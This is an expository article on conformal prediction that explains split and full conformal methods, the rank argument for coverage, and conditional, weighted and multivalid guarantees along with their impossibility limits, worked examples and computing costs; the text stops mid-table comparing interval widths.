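# Full and multicalibrated conformal prediction: coverage guarantees and computing costs

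## How conformal prediction works, and the split version as baseline

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for measuring the uncertainty of a model's predictions. An ordinary model returns one answer for each input, such as a price for a house or a label for an image. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses beforehand, such as 90 per cent. It works with any predictive model and any data distribution, provided that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The guarantee holds even when the model is bad, but the sets are then large.

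Conformal prediction grew out of work at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the 1990s. Gammerman (2025), in *Machine Learning*, reprints his 1996 inaugural lecture, in which he asked why anyone should derive a general rule from past examples just to classify a few new ones. Following Vladimir Vapnik, he called reasoning directly from past examples to new ones "transduction". Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) described the earliest form of conformal prediction in *Learning by Transduction*, a paper from 1998. They gave the new case each of its two possible labels in turn, and each time fitted a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a few of the training points. They used the number of those points to calculate a measure of confidence. Vovk, Gammerman and their colleagues developed this into full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate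 answer after adding that answer to the data.

Transduction increased computation, though Gammerman had hoped it would reduce it, because all the computations had to be repeated for every new case. In 2002 Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, went back to an ordinary rule, which they fitted once on part of the data, and used the rest to measure the rule's errors. They called this the inductive version. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, call the same procedure split conformal prediction. It is now the most widely used form of the method, and so the natural baseline for versions that need more computation.

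### Scores, thresholds and sets

The *context* x is the input for a prediction, such as a row of features, an image or a prompt. The *score* s(x, y), which many papers call the nonconformity score, is a number that is larger the worse a candidate answer y fits the model's prediction at x. The *prediction set* for x contains every candidate whose score is at or below a cut-off called the *threshold*. *Coverage* is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. The target is 1 − α, where α, the miscoverage rate, is the share of misses the user will accept.

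For a numerical answer, the usual score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the model's prediction. The prediction set is then an interval around f(x), equally wide for every context. Dividing the error by an estimate of how noisy the answer is at x gives intervals that are wider where prediction is harder. For classification, a common score is one minus the probability the model assigns to the label, so the set contains every label with a high enough probability.

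*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls the choice of score the most important decision in implementing the method. The choice does not affect whether the coverage guarantee holds, but it largely determines whether the sets are useful. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) points out that if the score is random noise, the sets are random samples of the possible labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage.

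The remaining assumption is that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite pool, although these are not independent. A series with a trend is not exchangeable, since its late values differ systematically from its early ones.

### The split algorithm

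Split conformal prediction has five steps.

1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a calibration set. Let n be the number of calibration points.
2. Fit the model on the training set alone. This fixes the score function s.
3. Compute the score of every calibration point at its true answer, which gives n numbers S₁, …, Sₙ.
4. Sort them, and take as threshold q the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
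5. For a new context x, output every candidate y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

If n = 99 and α = 0.1, then (1 − α)(n + 1) = 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Papadopoulos and his co-authors used 99 calibration points when they predicted house prices in Boston. With absolute errors as scores, one of their models gave 90 per cent intervals with a median width of $9,600. The 90th smallest error was therefore typically about $4,800, and the prediction set for a new house was the predicted price plus or minus that amount.

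The calibration points must stay out of the training set. Models fit their training points better than new points, so the 90th percentile of the training errors is too small. Lei and colleagues warn that intervals built from these errors can have coverage far below the target.

The "+ 1" in the formula keeps coverage from falling below the target. With 100 calibration points and a target of 90 per cent, using the 90th smallest score as the threshold would give coverage of 90/101, or about 89.1 per cent. The formula gives k = 91, which raises coverage to about 90.1 per cent. When the calibration set is very small, k can exceed n. There is then no k-th smallest score, so the threshold is infinite by convention and the prediction set contains every possible answer. A finite threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration points, which is 9 for a target of 90 per cent and 99 for a target of 99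 per cent.

### Why it covers: the rank argument

The proof that split conformal prediction reaches its target is short, and most of the stronger methods reuse some form of it. If we hold the training set fixed, s is a fixed function. The n calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, and applying the same function to each preserves this. The scores S₁, …, Sₙ and the new point's score Sₙ₊₁, computed with its true answer, are therefore exchangeable too.

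If no two of the n + 1 scores are equal, sorting them gives each a distinct rank. Because the scores are exchangeable, Sₙ₊₁ has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking each rank from 1 to n + 1.

The true answer is in the prediction set exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. This in turn happens exactly when the rank of Sₙ₊₁ is at most k. If the rank is at most k, then no more than k − 1 calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, and it cannot exceed the k-th smallest of them. If the rank is greater than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and it does exceed the k-th smallest. So, for k ≤ n,

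P(true answer in the set) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is 90/100. The inequality still holds when scores are tied. Breaking ties at random makes the rank uniform again, and a rank of at most k still implies Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. Ties at the threshold can only add cases where Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) presents the same reasoning using a bag that contains all n + 1 points. We can see the points but don't know which one is new, and each is equally likely to be it. At least a fraction 1 − α of the points have scores at or below the (1 − α)-quantile of all the scores in the bag.

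The argument does not depend on the quality of the model, the size of the sample or the form of the distribution. It does require that s treat the calibration points and the new point alike, and users can break this requirement without noticing. In an exercise from the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, someone has two fitted models, picks the one with the smaller error on the calibration set, and then calibrates it on those same points. The guarantee no longer holds, because the calibration scores have influenced the choice of score function while the new score has not.

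The probability in the result is called *marginal coverage* because it is averaged over everything random in the setting, which is the calibration set, the new context and its answer.

### How far coverage can exceed the target

A method could reach 90 per cent coverage by always returning enormous sets, so a lower bound alone is weak evidence of a good procedure. For scores without ties, the rank argument gives the coverage exactly, and rounding up adds less than one whole rank. Hence

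1 − α ≤ P(true answer in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 99 calibration points, coverage exceeds the target by at most one percentage point, and with 999, by at most 0.1 points. Lei and colleagues proved this upper bound for regression, assuming that the errors have a continuous joint distribution, which rules out ties. They write the bound as 2/(n + 2) because their n counts the whole data set, and only half of it is used for calibration.

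The condition that scores do not tie is mild for numerical answers but easy to violate elsewhere. If every candidate gets the same score, the prediction set contains all of them and coverage is 100 per cent, whatever the target. In general, the upper bound on coverage grows by the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), a paper on answering queries with several tiers of language models, used discrete scores, and the resulting ties sometimes put its measured miscoverage strictly below α. Breaking ties at random restores the original bound, though Angelopoulos and Bates note that practitioners usually leave this step out.

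Neither bound limits the size of the sets. A model that fits badly has large errors on the calibration points, which lead to a large threshold and wide intervals. The upper bound only limits how much wider the intervals can be than this model and score require, as measured by coverage.

### What it costs in computing and in data

Split conformal prediction requires one model fit, one pass over the calibration points and one sort. Each new context then takes one run of the model and one comparison with q per candidate answer. With absolute errors, no comparisons are needed because the set is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. In practice, the whole method takes about as much computation as training the model, which the user would have done anyway. Full conformal prediction, by contrast, needs a new fit for every candidate answer at every new context.

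Splitting leaves less data for training, because the calibration points cannot be used to train the model. A model trained on less data tends to make larger errors, which widen the intervals. This effect is small when data are plentiful but can be serious when they are scarce. For this reason, *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) finds the split version of lesser interest for surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow computer simulations and often have few data points to learn from.

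The house-price experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues gives some idea of the size of the effect. They ran the inductive method on 100 random splits of the data, each with 382 training points, 99 calibration points and 25 test points, and compared the results with those of two transductive methods. At the 90 per cent level, the median interval width was 9.5 for the inductive method and 7.5 for the better transductive method. At 95 per cent the widths were 11.8 and 9.3, but at 99 per cent the inductive intervals were narrower, at 15.6 compared with 18.8. The other transductive method gave wider intervals than the inductive one at all three levels.

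The 90 per cent intervals from splitting were about a quarter wider than the best alternative, but this probably overstates the effect of splitting. The inductive intervals in this comparison covered 95.2 per cent of the test cases, whereas random splits with 99 untied calibration scores should average 90 per cent, so the intervals were wider than they needed to be. The 99 per cent result is also weak evidence, because with 99 calibration points the threshold at that level is the largest score.

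How to divide the data between training and calibration is a matter of judgement. Lei and colleagues use equal halves for simplicity and suggest a larger training share when the regression procedure is complex. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (Das, Yaghooti and colleagues, 2026) derives the proportion that gives the shortest intervals and describes how to choose it from the data. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration points enough for most purposes. The marginal guarantee needs far fewer, but coverage varies around the average from one calibration set to another. With 1,000 points and a 90 per cent target, it typically lies between 88 and 92 per cent.

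The interval also depends on which random split was used. One way to try to reduce this dependence is to make N splits, run each at the stricter level 1 − α/N, and keep only the answers that all N sets contain. This preserves coverage, but Lei and colleagues showed that under fairly general conditions the result is wider than the interval from a single split once the sample is large, and they recommend splitting once.

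### What an average can hide

A method can achieve 90 per cent coverage on average while covering some inputs much less often than others. Suppose that 80 per cent of inputs are easy and the method covers them 98 per cent of the time, while the other 20 per cent are hard and it covers them 58 per cent of the time. Average coverage is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90, so the marginal guarantee holds. But the prediction sets for hard inputs miss the true value 42 per cent of the time and account for 84 per cent of all misses.

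These numbers can arise when the model's errors are normally distributed around zero, with a spread about 2.9 times as large on the hard inputs as on the easy ones. A constant-width interval that covers 90 per cent of cases overall then covers almost exactly 98 per cent of the easy cases and 58 per cent of the hard ones. More calibration data would not help, since the threshold is already correct for the population as a whole. Angelopoulos and Bates give a starker example, in which a method achieves 90 per cent coverage by always covering a group that makes up 90 per cent of the population and never covering the rest.

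A better score, such as the error divided by the estimated noise, can narrow the gap by widening the intervals for the hard inputs. If the noise estimate were perfect, the two rates in the normal example would be equal. But the rank argument doesn't guarantee coverage for either group separately, so the improvement depends on how good the estimate is. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) states in its subtitle that marginal validity is not enough for subgroup reliability.

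Stronger guarantees exist for groups on a list, for the calibration set actually drawn, or, strongest of all, for every single context. No method can provide the last of these with intervals of finite length unless it makes further assumptions. Full conformal prediction does not by itself provide any of these stronger guarantees. It avoids splitting the data, because every point serves for both training and calibration, but its coverage guarantee is also marginal, so the 98 and 58 per cent could arise there too.

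## Deciding which coverage guarantee to ask for

The marginal guarantee averages over both the inputs that may arrive and the calibration sets that the user might have collected. A stronger guarantee restricts one or both of these averages. A method can restrict one without restricting the other, so the user has to decide on each separately.

### How much the guarantee says about the input

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the problem with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure. Intervals with 95 per cent marginal coverage could miss the true effect for every patient under 25, if they make up no more than 5 per cent of patients.

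Let (X, Y) be a new case and C(x) the prediction set at context x. Let 1{…} equal 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The main coverage guarantees are listed below, roughly from weakest to strongest.

- *Marginal coverage*: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.
- *Group-conditional coverage*: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α for every group G on a list fixed in advance. The groups may overlap.
- *Weighted coverage*: E[w(X)(1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every weighting function w in a chosen class.
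- *Multivalid coverage*: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G, f(X) = q) = 1 − α for every listed group G and every value q of the threshold function f.
- *Input-conditional coverage*: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x, where "almost every" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero.

Multivalid coverage rules out a failure that group-conditional coverage permits. Suppose the threshold within one group is 5 for half the members and 15 for the other half, and coverage is 82 per cent at the low threshold and 98 per cent at the high one. The group then has exactly 90 per cent coverage overall, but the sets are least reliable where they are smallest, which is where a user is most likely to act on them.

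The groups can also depend on the true answer. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls the resulting guarantee label-conditional validity and applies it to spam filtering. Losing a genuine email usually does more harm than letting spam through, so the user may want to control the two error rates separately.

### The average calibration set or the one at hand

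Most users calibrate once and then apply the same threshold to many new cases. Let D be their calibration set. The coverage they will actually see in the long run is P(Y ∈ C(X) | D), which varies with D, and the marginal guarantee only fixes its mean. *Sample-conditional coverage*, also known as training-conditional or PAC ("probably approximately correct") coverage, is the requirement

P( P(Y ∈ C(X) | D) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ,

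where δ is the risk of an unlucky calibration set that the user will accept.

For split conformal prediction, if the scores have a continuous distribution, coverage given D follows exactly a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, where n is the number of calibration scores and the threshold is the k-th smallest of them. Let F(t) be the probability that a new score is at or below t. Coverage given D is then F evaluated at the threshold. The values F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so coverage is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers, which has this Beta distribution.

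With n = 99 calibration points and α = 0.1, coverage given the calibration set follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 0.9 and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2) = 0.09/101, so the standard deviation is about 0.03. About 46 per cent of calibration sets of this size give coverage below the 90 per cent target, and about 6 per cent give coverage below 85 per cent. Halving the standard deviation takes roughly four times as many calibration points.

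A user who wants to reach the target coverage with high probability can use a slightly larger threshold. With 1,000 calibration points and a 90 per cent target, the standard threshold is the 901st smallest score. By the Beta formula, the 916th smallest gives at least 90 per cent coverage for 95 per cent of calibration sets. Vovk also gives a simpler but cruder rule, which reduces α by √(ln(1/δ)/2n) and here gives the 940th smallest score.

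All of this requires independent draws, whereas marginal coverage requires only exchangeability. Suppose we draw all 100 cases in a pool at random without replacement and use the first 99 for calibration. Those 99 determine which case comes last, so coverage given D is either 0 or 1, although it averages 90 per cent.

Full conformal prediction has no general sample-conditional guarantee, even with independent data. For any distribution with continuous inputs, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score that makes it fail. They assign each input a number from 0 to n − 1, with all the numbers equally common in the population. A point's score is 1 if the numbers of all the other points add up, modulo n, to less than about αn, and 0 otherwise. The new point's score therefore depends only on the n old points. In about a fraction α of datasets, this score is 1 and enough of the old points score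 0 to put the threshold at 0, so the method misses every new case. In the remaining datasets it covers every new case, so marginal coverage still holds.

Nobody would choose this score in practice. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (Amann, 2025) shows that full conformal prediction reaches its target coverage for the data at hand, in the limit of large samples, if the score is stochastically bounded and stable. A score is stable if changing one data point changes it very little. This result gives no assurance for less stable models. According to *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, linear regression and the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, meet the stability conditions.

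*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) points out that a sample-conditional guarantee still averages over new inputs. It therefore doesn't guarantee coverage within a particular group, such as patients under 25.

### Why no method can cover every input

Input-conditional coverage would protect these patients, but Vovk, building on a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee it for all distributions. If the inputs are continuous, so that no single x has positive probability, a method with this guarantee must give a numerical answer a prediction set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. In classification, the set must include each label with probability at least 1 − α. With ten labels and a 90 per cent target, it therefore contains at least nine of them on average.

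Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Choose any context x and any answer y, however absurd. Let P be the true distribution, and let P′ be a second distribution that produces the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draws from P. Under P′ the context x has positive probability, and its answer is always y, because P has no chance of producing x itself. The method must work for P′ too, so with data from P′ it includes y in C(x) with probability at least 1 − α. But n draws from P′ contain the artificial pair with probability at most nε, and otherwise they are indistinguishable from draws from P. With data from P, therefore,

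P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α − nε.

Since ε can be as small as we like, the last term disappears. The method must allow for a spike at x, with any value of y, that its data would almost never reveal.

Infinite length follows from Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity reaches b with probability at most its mean divided by b. If C(x) has length at most a, it leaves out a length of at least b from the interval from 0 to a + b. Each point of that interval is missing from C(x) with probability at most α, so the expected length left out is at most α(a + b). The probability that C(x) has length at most a is therefore at most α(a + b)/b, which falls to α as b grows. Since this holds for every finite a, C(x) has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α.

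A method does equally well if it ignores the data and returns all possible answers with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. Any method that is valid for every distribution also gives useless sets for every distribution with continuous inputs, even the smoothest ones.

Users who can accept more assumptions can get or approach input-conditional coverage. If x has positive probability, for example when it is one of five hospital wards, the user can calibrate on earlier cases with the same x. If the answer is a linear function of x plus normal noise of constant spread, the textbook least-squares interval has exact coverage at every x. Under weaker smoothness assumptions, some methods approach input-conditional coverage as the sample grows.

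### Allowing exceptions for small groups

A natural compromise is to require coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, and to accept lower coverage in smaller groups. A trivial way to do this is to keep the overall miscoverage rate at or below αδ. Even if all the misses fall in one group of share δ, that group's miscoverage rate is then at most αδ/δ = α. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the user would run split conformal prediction at 99.5 per cent coverage instead of 95.

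Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method does better. Suppose that the errors are normal with the same spread everywhere. An interval of ±1.96 standard deviations around the true mean then covers 95 per cent of cases at every x. But by their lower bound, a method that guarantees 95 per cent coverage for all distributions and all groups that make up at least 10 per cent of the population needs an average length equal to that of ±2.81 standard deviations, which is 43 per cent wider. The extra width is needed even though this population has no badly served group.

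The reason is that "every group" includes groups that nobody would care about. With continuous inputs, no two cases share the same x, so in any finite pool of cases some set of x values contains exactly the cases whose answers turned out to be extreme. A method that covers all large groups must cover these too, so its intervals have to extend into the tails of the answer distribution. The compromise works only when the user restricts which groups count, for example to a list or to patients similar to one another.

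### Coverage as a collection of weighted averages

Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès found a more general way to restrict the demand. It rests on an equivalence that Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves in a few lines. Let p(x) = P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) be the coverage at x. If we average over the answer first, then for any bounded weighting function w,

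E[w(X)(1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = E[w(X)(p(X) − (1 − α))].

Coverage is exactly on target at almost every input if and only if the weighted average is zero for every w. If p(x) = 1 − α for almost every x, the right-hand side is zero for every w. Conversely, if it is zero for every w, it is zero for the w that equals 1 where coverage is above the target, −1 where it is below and 0 where it is equal. For this w, the right-hand side is E|p(X) − (1 − α)|, the average size of the coverage error, which is zero only if p(x) = 1 − α almost everywhere.

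The full guarantee is impossible to meet because the weighting in this argument depends on knowing where coverage is too high or too low. A method can meet a weaker guarantee that only has to hold for a smaller class of weightings.

If the class contains only constants, the condition reduces to P(Y ∈ C(X)) = 1 − α, which is marginal coverage. If it also contains the indicator w(x) = 1{x ∈ G}, the condition includes

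P(X ∈ G) × (P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) − (1 − α)) = 0,

which is coverage at the target level within G. In the earlier example with 98 per cent coverage on easy inputs and 58 per cent on hard ones, the indicator of the easy group gives 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 and that of the hard group gives 0.2 × (−0.32) = −0.064. A constant weighting adds the two and gets zero, so it cannot detect the problem.

Other weightings represent populations that differ from the one behind the data. If w is non-negative and rises with age, the condition means that coverage would also be right in an older population, in which each patient counts in proportion to w. The user can choose d features of the input, such as age, income and membership of several overlapping groups, and require the condition to hold for all their linear combinations. Because the condition is linear in w, this amounts to d equations, one per feature.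 Multivalid coverage uses weightings that indicate when x ∈ G and f(x) = q both hold, so its class of weightings depends on the fitted threshold.

Weighted guarantees also differ in how they treat the calibration set. Gibbs and his co-authors average over it in their own method, conditional calibration, and reach the target up to an interpolation error that is typically small. Duchi studies a cheaper method that fits the threshold function once on held-out data, and his guarantee holds with high probability for the set at hand. For all non-negative weightings in a d-dimensional class at once, coverage falls short by at most a constant times

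√( α(1 − α) d log n / (n E[w(X)]) ).

When w is a group indicator, E[w(X)] is the group's share of the population. The allowance for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population is therefore ten times the allowance for the whole population. Adding features to the class increases the allowance for every group and for the whole population.

### What work in 2026 adds about the limits

The impossibility theorem excludes coverage at every input, but the marginal guarantee already says something about most of them. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, applies Markov's inequality to the miscoverage rate at a random input. The mean of that rate is at most α, so

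P( p(X) ≥ 1 − α/δ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With a 90 per cent target and δ = 0.2, at least 80 per cent of inputs have coverage of 50 per cent or more. With δ = 0.5, at least half have coverage of 80 per cent or more. These bounds need no assumption beyond marginal coverage. They are consistent with the impossibility theorem because they give no useful guarantee once δ is as small as α. They also do not identify the inputs with poor coverage.

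Colombo derives a second bound from Cantelli's inequality, which uses the variance of coverage across inputs:

P( p(X) ≥ 1 − α − √(Var(p(X))(1 − δ)/δ) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for α < ½.

If the variance is unknown, the user has to insert its largest possible value, α(1 − α), and the result is never better than the Markov bound where that bound is informative. A small known variance improves the result. With α = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, which is typical of the estimates in Colombo's experiments, the lower bound on coverage rises from 50 to 65 per cent.

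The variance is hard to establish from data. Colombo's theorem for this case assumes an estimate of p(x) with a known error bound at every x, which is hard to justify without assumptions about how coverage varies with the input. The theorem also adds an allowance for sampling error, which is about 0.13 with 1,000 evaluation points and 95 per cent confidence, whereas the variance itself cannot exceed 0.0475 at this target. At ordinary sample sizes, the variance is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for obtaining guarantees.

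Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the limits from classical statistics. They treat a prediction set as the answers y that a test does not reject when y is filled in for the missing value. For conformal prediction, this is a permutation test of whether all n + 1 points are exchangeable. Coverage then corresponds to a low rate of false rejections, and small sets to high power, the ability to reject wrong answers.

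Under the universality theorem, any method that guarantees marginal coverage for every exchangeable distribution is a conformal method for some score. The guarantee must hold even when the data are a fixed bag of n + 1 points in random order, so the test that decides whether to include a candidate answer in the prediction set must control its error rate within every possible bag. Only permutation tests do this. A user who wants marginal coverage under exchangeability alone therefore gains nothing by looking outside conformal prediction and only has to choose the score. The score that gives the smallest average set size is one divided by the probability density of the answer given the input, which the user has to estimate in practice.

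The impossibility theorem assumes independent data and coverage at every x in the support of the inputs, which is slightly stronger than coverage at almost every x. Consider a context x₀ of probability zero, and a test that rejects any answer outside the set at x₀. Suppose answers are drawn uniformly from all possible values. This could be the true distribution at x₀, and the data can't rule it out because x₀ never appears in them. The test can therefore reject such answers with probability at most α, so the expected size of the set at x₀ is at least a fraction 1 − α of the whole answer space, or infinite if that space is infinite. Vovk found the same limit, and it applies to any method of constructing sets, conformal or not.

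### Which method aims at which guarantee

Methods that try to improve on marginal coverage can adapt either the score or the threshold to the input. Min, Peng and Zou (2026) classify methods this way in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*. They trace the coverage error at a given input to three sources: a badly estimated score, too few calibration points, and a mismatch between the method's threshold and the one that input needs. More data reduces the first two errors, but the mismatch remains unless the score or the threshold adapts. Their results assume independent data and fairly regular score distributions, so they explain when methods approach input-conditional coverage but don't guarantee it for every distribution.

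In the table, "set at hand" means a sample-conditional guarantee, which in every row requires independent data.

| Method | Guarantee about the input | Average over calibration sets, or the set at hand |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Marginal | Average; also the set at hand, with a slightly larger threshold |
| Full conformal prediction | Marginal | Average; the set at hand only for stable scores, in large samples |
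| Split conformal prediction with a score adapted to the input | Marginal; approaches input-conditional coverage under regularity assumptions | As for split conformal prediction |
| Separate split thresholds for groups that do not overlap | Group-conditional | Average; also the set at hand, with a larger threshold that depends on the group's own number of points |
| Threshold function fitted once on held-out data | Weighted, approximately; includes overlapping groups | Set at hand, with high probability |
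| Multicalibrated thresholds | Multivalid, approximately | Set at hand, with high probability, if the score distribution is smooth |
| Conditional calibration | Weighted, up to a small interpolation error; includes overlapping groups | Average |
| None with useful sets | Input-conditional, for all distributions with continuous inputs | Neither |

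## Running full conformal prediction by refitting the model

Split conformal prediction holds some data back from training because a model fits its own training points better than new ones. Full conformal prediction instead removes this imbalance by training the model on the new point as well. The true answer for that point is unknown, so the method fits a new model for each possible answer.

### The algorithm

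Suppose we have n data points and a new context x.

1. Pick a candidate answer y and add the point (x, y) to the data, which makes n + 1 points.
2. Fit the model to all n + 1 points.
3. Score all n + 1 points with this model. Call the scores of the old points S₁(y), …, Sₙ(y) and the score of the new point Sₙ₊₁(y).
4. Take as threshold q(y) the k-th smallest of the n old scores, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.
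5. Keep y if Sₙ₊₁(y) ≤ q(y).
6. Repeat for every other candidate. The prediction set contains the candidates that were kept.

The formula for k is the same as in the split method, but n is now the size of the whole dataset. The threshold depends on y because each candidate value of y produces a different model.

Step 5 is equivalent to a test. Define

p(y) = (1 + number of old points with Sᵢ(y) ≥ Sₙ₊₁(y)) / (n + 1).

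Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the prediction set contains exactly the candidates with p(y) > α. They also treat split conformal prediction as a special case, in which the score comes from a model fitted earlier on data other than the n + 1 points. The threshold is then the same for every candidate, and no refitting is needed.

### Why the fit must treat all points alike

The coverage guarantee requires exchangeable data and a *symmetric* score, one that stays the same when we reorder the points used to fit the model.

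When the candidate is the true answer, all n + 1 points are real data, and they are exchangeable. A symmetric fit depends only on which points are present, so reordering the points only reorders their scores. The scores are therefore exchangeable too, and the rank argument from the split method applies. With no ties, the new score has rank k or lower with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise this probability. The method keeps the true answer whenever the new score has rank k or lower.

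Coverage depends only on the round in which the candidate label is the true one. The fits with wrong candidates affect the size of the set, and the method has to run them because the true label is unknown. Overfitting doesn't reduce coverage, because the model overfits the new point just as much as the old ones.

When the scores have no ties, the upper bound on coverage, 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), also holds here, where n is now the size of the whole dataset.

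Symmetry is easy to break in practice. A forecasting model breaks it by giving recent observations more weight, and a training run breaks it by going through the data in a fixed order. Training can still involve randomness. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, note that stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model on randomly drawn data points, is symmetric if it draws them uniformly. Tuning counts as part of the fit, so a user who chooses a penalty by cross-validation on the n old points and keeps it for every refit has treated the new point differently from the old ones. Some methods are asymmetric by construction. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* had to modify the procedure for sparse surrogate models because their regression algorithm is not symmetric.

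### Four data points worked by hand

The smallest useful example has no inputs. The data are 2, 4, 5 and 9, the model is the sample mean, the score is the absolute residual, and α = 0.2.

Adding a candidate y changes the mean to (20 + y)/5. The candidate's residual is |y − (20 + y)/5| = 4|y − 5|/5. Since k = ⌈0.8 × 5⌉ = 4, the threshold is the largest residual among the four old points. The method therefore keeps y unless it is further from the new mean than every old point.

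For a high candidate, the old point that matters is 2, whose residual is (10 + y)/5. The candidate stays in the prediction set as long as 4(y − 5) ≤ 10 + y, which gives y ≤ 10. For a low candidate, the old point that matters is 9, whose residual is (25 − y)/5. The candidate stays in as long as 4(5 − y) ≤ 25 − y, which gives y ≥ −5/3. The prediction set is therefore [−5/3, 10].

| Candidate y | Mean of the five values | Residual of y | Largest old residual | p(y) | Kept? |
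|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 0.2 | No |
| −5/3 | 11/3 | 16/3 | 16/3 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 7 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 12 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 | No |

The prediction set excludes the new value only when that value is the furthest of the five from their mean. If the values are exchangeable and no two residuals tie, this happens with probability 1/5, so coverage is exactly 80 per cent.

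Without the refits, the interval would be the mean of the four old values, 5, plus or minus their largest residual, 4. That gives [1, 9], which is too short. With the sample mean and this threshold, the interval from the fit to the old values alone always lies inside the full conformal set, so it cannot reach 80 per cent coverage except in degenerate cases.

Suppose split conformal prediction uses two of the same four points to compute the mean and the other two for calibration. Then k = ⌈0.8 × 3⌉ = 3, but there are only two calibration scores, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set is the whole line. The same happens with three calibration points, because k is then 4. An 80 per cent target requires four calibration points, which would leave none for computing the mean. Full conformal prediction gets a finite interval because it uses all four points both to compute the mean and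 to calibrate. The same minimum still applies to its whole dataset, so a 90 per cent target requires nine points, and with these four it would also return the whole line.

### Counting the fits

Full conformal prediction needs 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 fits to produce prediction sets for 1,000 new inputs with 200 candidate answers each, while split conformal prediction needs only one. The 200,000 fits take about 56 hours of computing if each takes a second, and about 23 years if each takes an hour.

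The split method also fits the model only once, whereas the full method refits it for every new context. Users can do this refitting in advance only if they know which contexts will arrive, and the full method needs the training data at every prediction.

The amount of computing depends on the type of answer. With a short list of labels, the method can try them all. Ten labels and 1,000 inputs take 10,000 fits, which is feasible for a small model, and the resulting sets are exact. A continuous answer has infinitely many candidates, so the simplest implementation tries a grid of values and reports everything between the smallest and largest it keeps. The endpoints are only as precise as the grid. In the four-point example, a grid of whole numbers would return [−1, 10] and miss the values between −5/3 and −1. The grid must also be wide enough to cover the whole set.

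The candidate values kept in the prediction set might not form an interval, because the threshold changes with each candidate. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (Liang and Barber, 2023) states that they often do in practice. For some models, algebra or approximation can replace most of the refits.

### Do the refits make the sets smaller?

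The usual argument for the extra computing is that the model trains on all the data, so its errors are smaller and the prediction sets narrower. Lei and colleagues measured the effect in simulations with a 90 per cent coverage target, averaging over 50 repetitions. They used ordinary linear regression for the low-dimensional problems, which had 100 data points and 10 features. For the high-dimensional problems, which had 500 points and 490 features, they used ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. The split method divided the data into equal halves.

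| Data | Points, features | Full: mean width | Split: mean width | Split relative to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise | 100, 10 | 3.53 | 3.84 | +9% |
| Nonlinear, heavy-tailed noise | 100, 10 | 6.59 | 7.38 | +12% |
| Linear, uneven heavy-tailed noise, correlated features | 100, 10 | 20.61 | 24.88 | +21% |
| Linear, normal noise | 500, 490 | 3.35 | 3.38 | +1% |
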